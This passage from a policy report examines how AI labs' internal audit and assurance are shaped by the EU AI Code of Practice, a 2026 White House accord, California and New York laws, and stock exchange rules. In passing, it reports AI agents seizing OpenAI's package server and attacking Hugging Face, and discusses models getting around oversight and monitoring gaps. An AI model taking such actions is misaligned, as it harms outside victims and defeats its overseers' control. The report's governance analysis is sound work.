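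Whoever provides assurance must give it to the part of the board that supervises the executives, or to another suitable independent body. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might qualify as such a body.

Under the code, the executive who monitors risk must not also be responsible for research or product development. Oddly, Commitment 8 has no matching rule for the head of assurance, and it doesn't cover who appoints, pays or dismisses that person. Giving that job to the head of research would surely defeat the purpose of separating the roles, but the code could still allow a less obvious conflict, such as the chief executive setting the head of assurance's bonus. Sullivan and Ebbers had that kind of control over Cooper at WorldCom.

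### What the checker gets to see

Under the code, a company's board and top executives must make sure that everyone with one of the four roles has appropriate resources, including staff, money, computing power, and "access to information and knowledge". It's good that the list includes computing power, because an auditor who can run a model doesn't have to rely on the evaluation team's account of it. NASA's safety staff had no similar way to test what the engineers told them.

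But the duty doesn't require the unrestricted access that the IIA wants in an audit charter. The access only has to be "appropriate" to the risks, so a research director could argue that an auditor doesn't need to see a certain log. The code provides no procedure for settling such a dispute, so an auditor would still need a charter that sends these disputes to the board.

A recital in the code says that information about an incident is "often dispersed and may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company notices the incident, so companies should keep track of it beforehand. Companies must also record the key decisions in their risk assessments, but they don't have to keep those records in one place, as long as they can compile them when the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, asks. That may be enough for a regulator with a specific question, but it is less helpful to an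 internal auditor who is still working out what to ask.

Companies also promise to encourage a healthy attitude to risk. One example in the code is anonymous surveys in which staff say they are comfortable raising concerns. Another is not retaliating against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks. That example doesn't mention people who talk to an internal auditor or an outside assessor, so it wouldn't clearly have covered Korbak's dealings with METR.

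### Who signed the code, and what happens if they break it

The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains Commitment 8. Newswav's *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* reports that Meta refused to sign and said the code restricts innovation.

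Meta must still obey the AI Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), a company that doesn't follow the code has to demonstrate compliance in some other way, so Meta would have to persuade the Commission that its own arrangements were adequate. For signatories, the European Commission (2025) said it would focus its enforcement on whether they keep to the code. A signatory with no credible assurance role could therefore expect questions about it.

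A company that breaches Commitment 8 doesn't automatically breach the Act, but it loses its easiest way to prove compliance. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026 and let it demand information, get access to models and order recalls. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

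The Commission can learn how each signatory has assigned the four roles, since the company must describe this in its safety framework, but checking that the auditor has done any work takes more effort. When the code came out, the experts who had led the drafting of the safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people. They had assumed that only about five to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter, but expected hundreds of models to pass the Act's computing power threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed that threshold.

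The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach to the AI Office within five days of learning, or having good reason to suspect, that its model was involved, so the deadline depends on what the company has worked out. On 20 July, OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers of Hugging Face. The five days for that attack would have started then, although staff had seen related behaviour since May. One could argue that they should have started around 5 July, when responders discovered that agents had taken control of OpenAI's own package server.

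Companies must send these reports to regulators, but they don't have to send them to victims. If OpenAI had faced the same deadline for telling victims, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by 17 August instead of 10 September.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* (Hindustan Times) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but didn't sign.

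The accord has four layers. Companies should have controls that monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team should check that these controls work and that somebody fixes the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive reports from everyone involved and make sure the company deals with the problems.

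The internal team's job is very close to internal audit, and its reports go to directors. This commitment is in some ways plainer than the EU code's, because it lacks the words "if available". But the accord doesn't give the team a right to any particular information, or prevent the chief executive from choosing the team's members, setting their pay or moving them to other work.

A company that ignores the accord faces no legal consequences. The National Law Review, a legal publication, notes that the accord imposes no penalties and names no agency to supervise the companies. Trump called it "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

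The promise carries no penalties, but it can still have some effect. Six chief executives or presidents signed it, and a director at any of their companies can now ask to meet the internal team. A state attorney general might also argue that a company misled the public if it advertised these audits and never carried them out. California's lawsuit against OpenAI already includes a claim that the company gave false assurances about its testing.

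### Deadlines for the signatories

The White House set up an AI task force, which formally adopted its charter in October, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. On 3 December, the task force met representatives of the signatories, with SpaceX attending for xAI, which it now owns. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that the White House announced afterwards:

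| Date | What the companies agreed to |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | "Aim" to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the accord |

The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards, so they may start work without agreed criteria. Until the standards are ready, they could audit against the company's safety framework, as in the earlier example.

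The internal team's task may also have changed. In September, it was supposed to check whether the controls work. In the December statement, the internal team and the outside auditor are to "monitor model safety", which sounds more like a safety team's job. The White House may have summarised loosely. But a company that takes the December wording literally could meet the deadline by renaming its existing safety team, and would still have nobody to check that team's work.

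Companies without an outside auditor had 28 days after the meeting to hire one. That is enough time to sign a contract, but probably not to negotiate access to unreleased models, given how much OpenAI and Transluce left for later. OpenAI counts its four embedded assessments towards the accord, but they are too narrow in scope for a board committee to rely on alone.

The board committee is the easiest part of the accord to carry out, but it has the least strict deadline. Directors can meet within a week, so a company whose committee hasn't met by the end of January could not easily attribute the delay to technical difficulties.

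### What counts as independent

The accord calls both the outside auditor and the board committee "independent" without defining the word. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An assessor might review controls it had helped design, or agree to a scope too narrow to cover the main risks. Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their commercial relationships, and independent review of their work.

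Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance and could gain business from stricter qualifications. But the National Law Review, which doesn't sell audits, makes the same criticism. It adds that the accord doesn't require companies to publish the auditors' reports, so the public may have to take a company's word that it passed. The publication finds these omissions understandable in such a short voluntary agreement.

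A definition of independence can be short. The EU code treats an outside party as independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and is otherwise free from its control when reaching conclusions. Some cases would still be hard to judge. An audit firm that gets 2% of its income from a lab is probably independent of it, and one that gets 60% probably isn't, but the code sets no limit between them. Goodfire, which works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, would be a doubtful choice for the accord's outside auditor.

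A very strict definition of independence could exclude almost everyone who knows enough to do the job. METR, for example, has used free computing credits from OpenAI. Disclosing conflicts of interest may be a better first step than banning them, because a board or a reader can then decide how much weight to give the report. A few conflicts, such as reviewing one's own work or owning shares in the lab, are serious enough to ban.

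Independence from management may not be enough for the board committee. Mark Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes at Meta, so he can replace even directors who have no other connection to him. At OpenAI, most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the board of the business they oversee. A committee at either company could still do good work, but requiring the company to explain publicly why a member left would help.

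### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, are binding. Both require the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, review it every year and report serious incidents. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the two laws, and most of the table draws on it.

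| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | None | Developers register and renew every two years |
| Risks from internal use | Confidential summary to the state each quarter | Confidential summary to the state each quarter |
| Critical safety incident | Report within 15 days | Report within 72 hours |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Report within 24 hours | Report within 24 hours |
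| Anonymous reports by staff | Company must offer a channel | No such duty |
| Independent check of the company's account | None | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Neither law requires an internal audit team, but SB 53 requires the framework to describe the internal governance practices that ensure the company carries it out. Internal audit would be one way to meet this requirement, but a compliance officer who reports to the chief executive might also be enough.

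SB 53's reporting channel helps directors more directly. A large developer must let certain employees report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law anonymously, and must update the employee who made the report each month on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors. If a report accuses one of them of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share it with that person. This requirement is better than a promise of regular briefings, because executives can't decide that a complaint is too minor for the board.

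However, the channel is only for employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An evaluator would qualify, but the infrastructure engineer in the earlier example, who noticed that the monitors didn't cover some internal jobs, might not. People who don't work on risk often know relevant facts about it, so a lab would do well to open the channel to everyone.

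The penalties are small for companies of this size. If a two-month delay to a release would cost a lab $500 million, a $1 million fine won't change its decision. Bad publicity and the chance of a larger lawsuit probably matter more.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual independent audits from 2028, which would supply the outside check that California and New York lack. Internal auditors could check the models that a lab releases between these audits. They could also give the outside auditors an initial list of models, which would save them some of the time needed to find out what exists.

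Two California bills from 2025 deal with who does the auditing. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and a certified developer would have gained some protection from lawsuits over harm. That would give labs a strong reason to seek certification, but also a reason to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have AI auditors enrol with a state agency and would let people report an auditor's misconduct. It is aimed at outside auditors, so it would do little for an internal auditor whose chief executive pressures her.

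### Stock exchange rules

The NYSE requires each listed company to have an internal audit function, which gives management and the audit committee ongoing assessments of the company's risk management and internal controls. The company may hire an outside firm for this, but not the one that audits its accounts. The audit committee must oversee the function's performance and meet periodically with the internal auditors without management present. After an initial public offering, a company has a year to set the function up.

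The rule requires much less than the IIA's Standards. It doesn't reserve the hiring and firing of the chief auditor for the board or guarantee access to records. A company that breaks the rule must tell the exchange, which can issue a public reprimand and eventually remove the company's shares from trading.

Nasdaq, the other large American exchange, has no equivalent rule. It proposed one in 2013 but withdrew it after companies objected, partly to the cost. Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia all have their main listings on Nasdaq, so their exchange doesn't require them to have internal auditors, though they are large enough to have them anyway.

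Whether a listing would require Anthropic or OpenAI to have internal audit therefore depends on the exchange they choose. A company planning to sell shares can submit a draft prospectus to the SEC confidentially, so its arrangements may not become public until shortly before the sale. In the public version, the company must describe the main risks to its business, but it doesn't have to say whether internal auditors have ever looked at a test for dangerous capabilities, so investors would have to ask. OpenAI already has an Audit & Risk Committee because of the conditions on its restructuring, and a chief audit executive could report to that committee.

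A listing rule also can't make an audit team effective. Equifax and Wells Fargo were both listed on the NYSE and had the internal audit function the rule requires.

### Whether financial auditors would look at models

Internal auditors at a newly listed lab would have a lot of financial work to do before they got to the models. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess the company's controls over financial reporting every year, and internal auditors often do much of the testing. The deadline is fixed, the outside accountants want the results, and executives have to certify the accounts personally.

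Suppose a lab's audit team has 1,000 working days in a year and spends 600 on financial controls and 250 on ordinary security and privacy. That leaves 150 days, but Gomez and colleagues' sample plan gives 280 to three AI subjects. The team would have to drop at least one of them, even if nobody ordered the auditors to stay away from it. The 1,000, 600 and 250 days are invented, but WorldCom's auditors postponed auditing line costs each year in roughly this way.

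There are still reasons to expect internal auditors to pay some attention to models. The NYSE's rule refers to risk management in general, not only to accounts. If an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the result can be lawsuits, lost customers and a paused training run, all of which affect the share price. Equifax's audit of software patches shows that auditors at a listed company can go well beyond bookkeeping when the company includes such work in the audit plan.

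Expertise is the harder problem, because few accountants can judge an evaluation of a model's dangerous abilities. Without specialists, an audit team might report accurately on the paperwork but leave directors thinking it had also assessed the danger. A board can prevent this by setting aside a separate budget for model risk, including audit days that can't be used for finance work.

### Where internal models escape the rules

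Product laws usually start to apply when a company sells something. Kwon and Casper compared the rules in force or proposed by January 2026 and found that each has some gap that can leave out models used only inside a lab.

The clearest gap is in the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in Congress in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. But its main sanction is a ban on deploying a model whose developer hasn't complied, and it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A lab could use a dangerous model internally for years without triggering the ban. The department could request the weights during that time, but only if it knew the company was covered by the bill.

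The EU's AI Act reaches further, covering systems that a company puts into service for its own use. Kwon and Casper think most general-purpose models used internally would fall under it once the company connects them to tools and other software. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but this exemption shouldn't cover a model that helps develop commercial products. Nobody has tested these readings in court.

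Even if the Act applies to an internal model, the Commission learns less about it than about a released one. A company must send the Commission a detailed report on a model's abilities and evaluations when it puts the model on the market. For a model used only internally, the Commission mostly gets the company's general framework, plus a report if there is a serious incident. On this reading, the Commission might have learned only after the Hugging Face attack what the unreleased model behind most of it could do.

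Laws in California and New York explicitly require developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. Developers must review those assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Neither law defines "extensively". A lab might reasonably say that 20 researchers trying out a model don't amount to extensive use, but it could also say this about 1,200 agents in a test, which would be much less reassuring.

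Internal models also change without the clear versions customers expect, and the company decides which changes are big enough to report. For example, a lab might count a model as substantially modified when its score on a hacking test rises by 5%. If staff made ten updates in a quarter and each raised the score by 3%, the total rise would be about 34% (1.03^10), but no single update would reach the threshold. An internal auditor could catch this by comparing the current model with the last one that evaluators fully tested, instead of with the previous version.

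Regulators also face a problem that Kwon and Casper describe as circular. They need to know how much computing power a model used and what it can do before they can tell whether the law covers it, but they may have no authority to demand those facts until they know the law applies. New York's register lists the companies the state would need to ask, but not their internal models.

The quarterly summaries required in California and New York don't solve this, because the states receive the company's conclusions without the test data. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees shows how a summary can be wrong even when a company answers questions candidly. Neither the states nor anyone inside the company has to check the summary against the lab's records. A lab's board could have internal auditors make this check each quarter before the summary goes out, starting from the access logs to make sure no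 model is missing.

The White House Accord is legally the weakest of these documents, but it covers internal models fairly well because companies are supposed to monitor models during training as well as deployment. The NYSE's rule also applies whether or not a model is released, since it covers how the whole company manages risk. Under both, what auditors can see of internal models depends on what the board puts in their charter.
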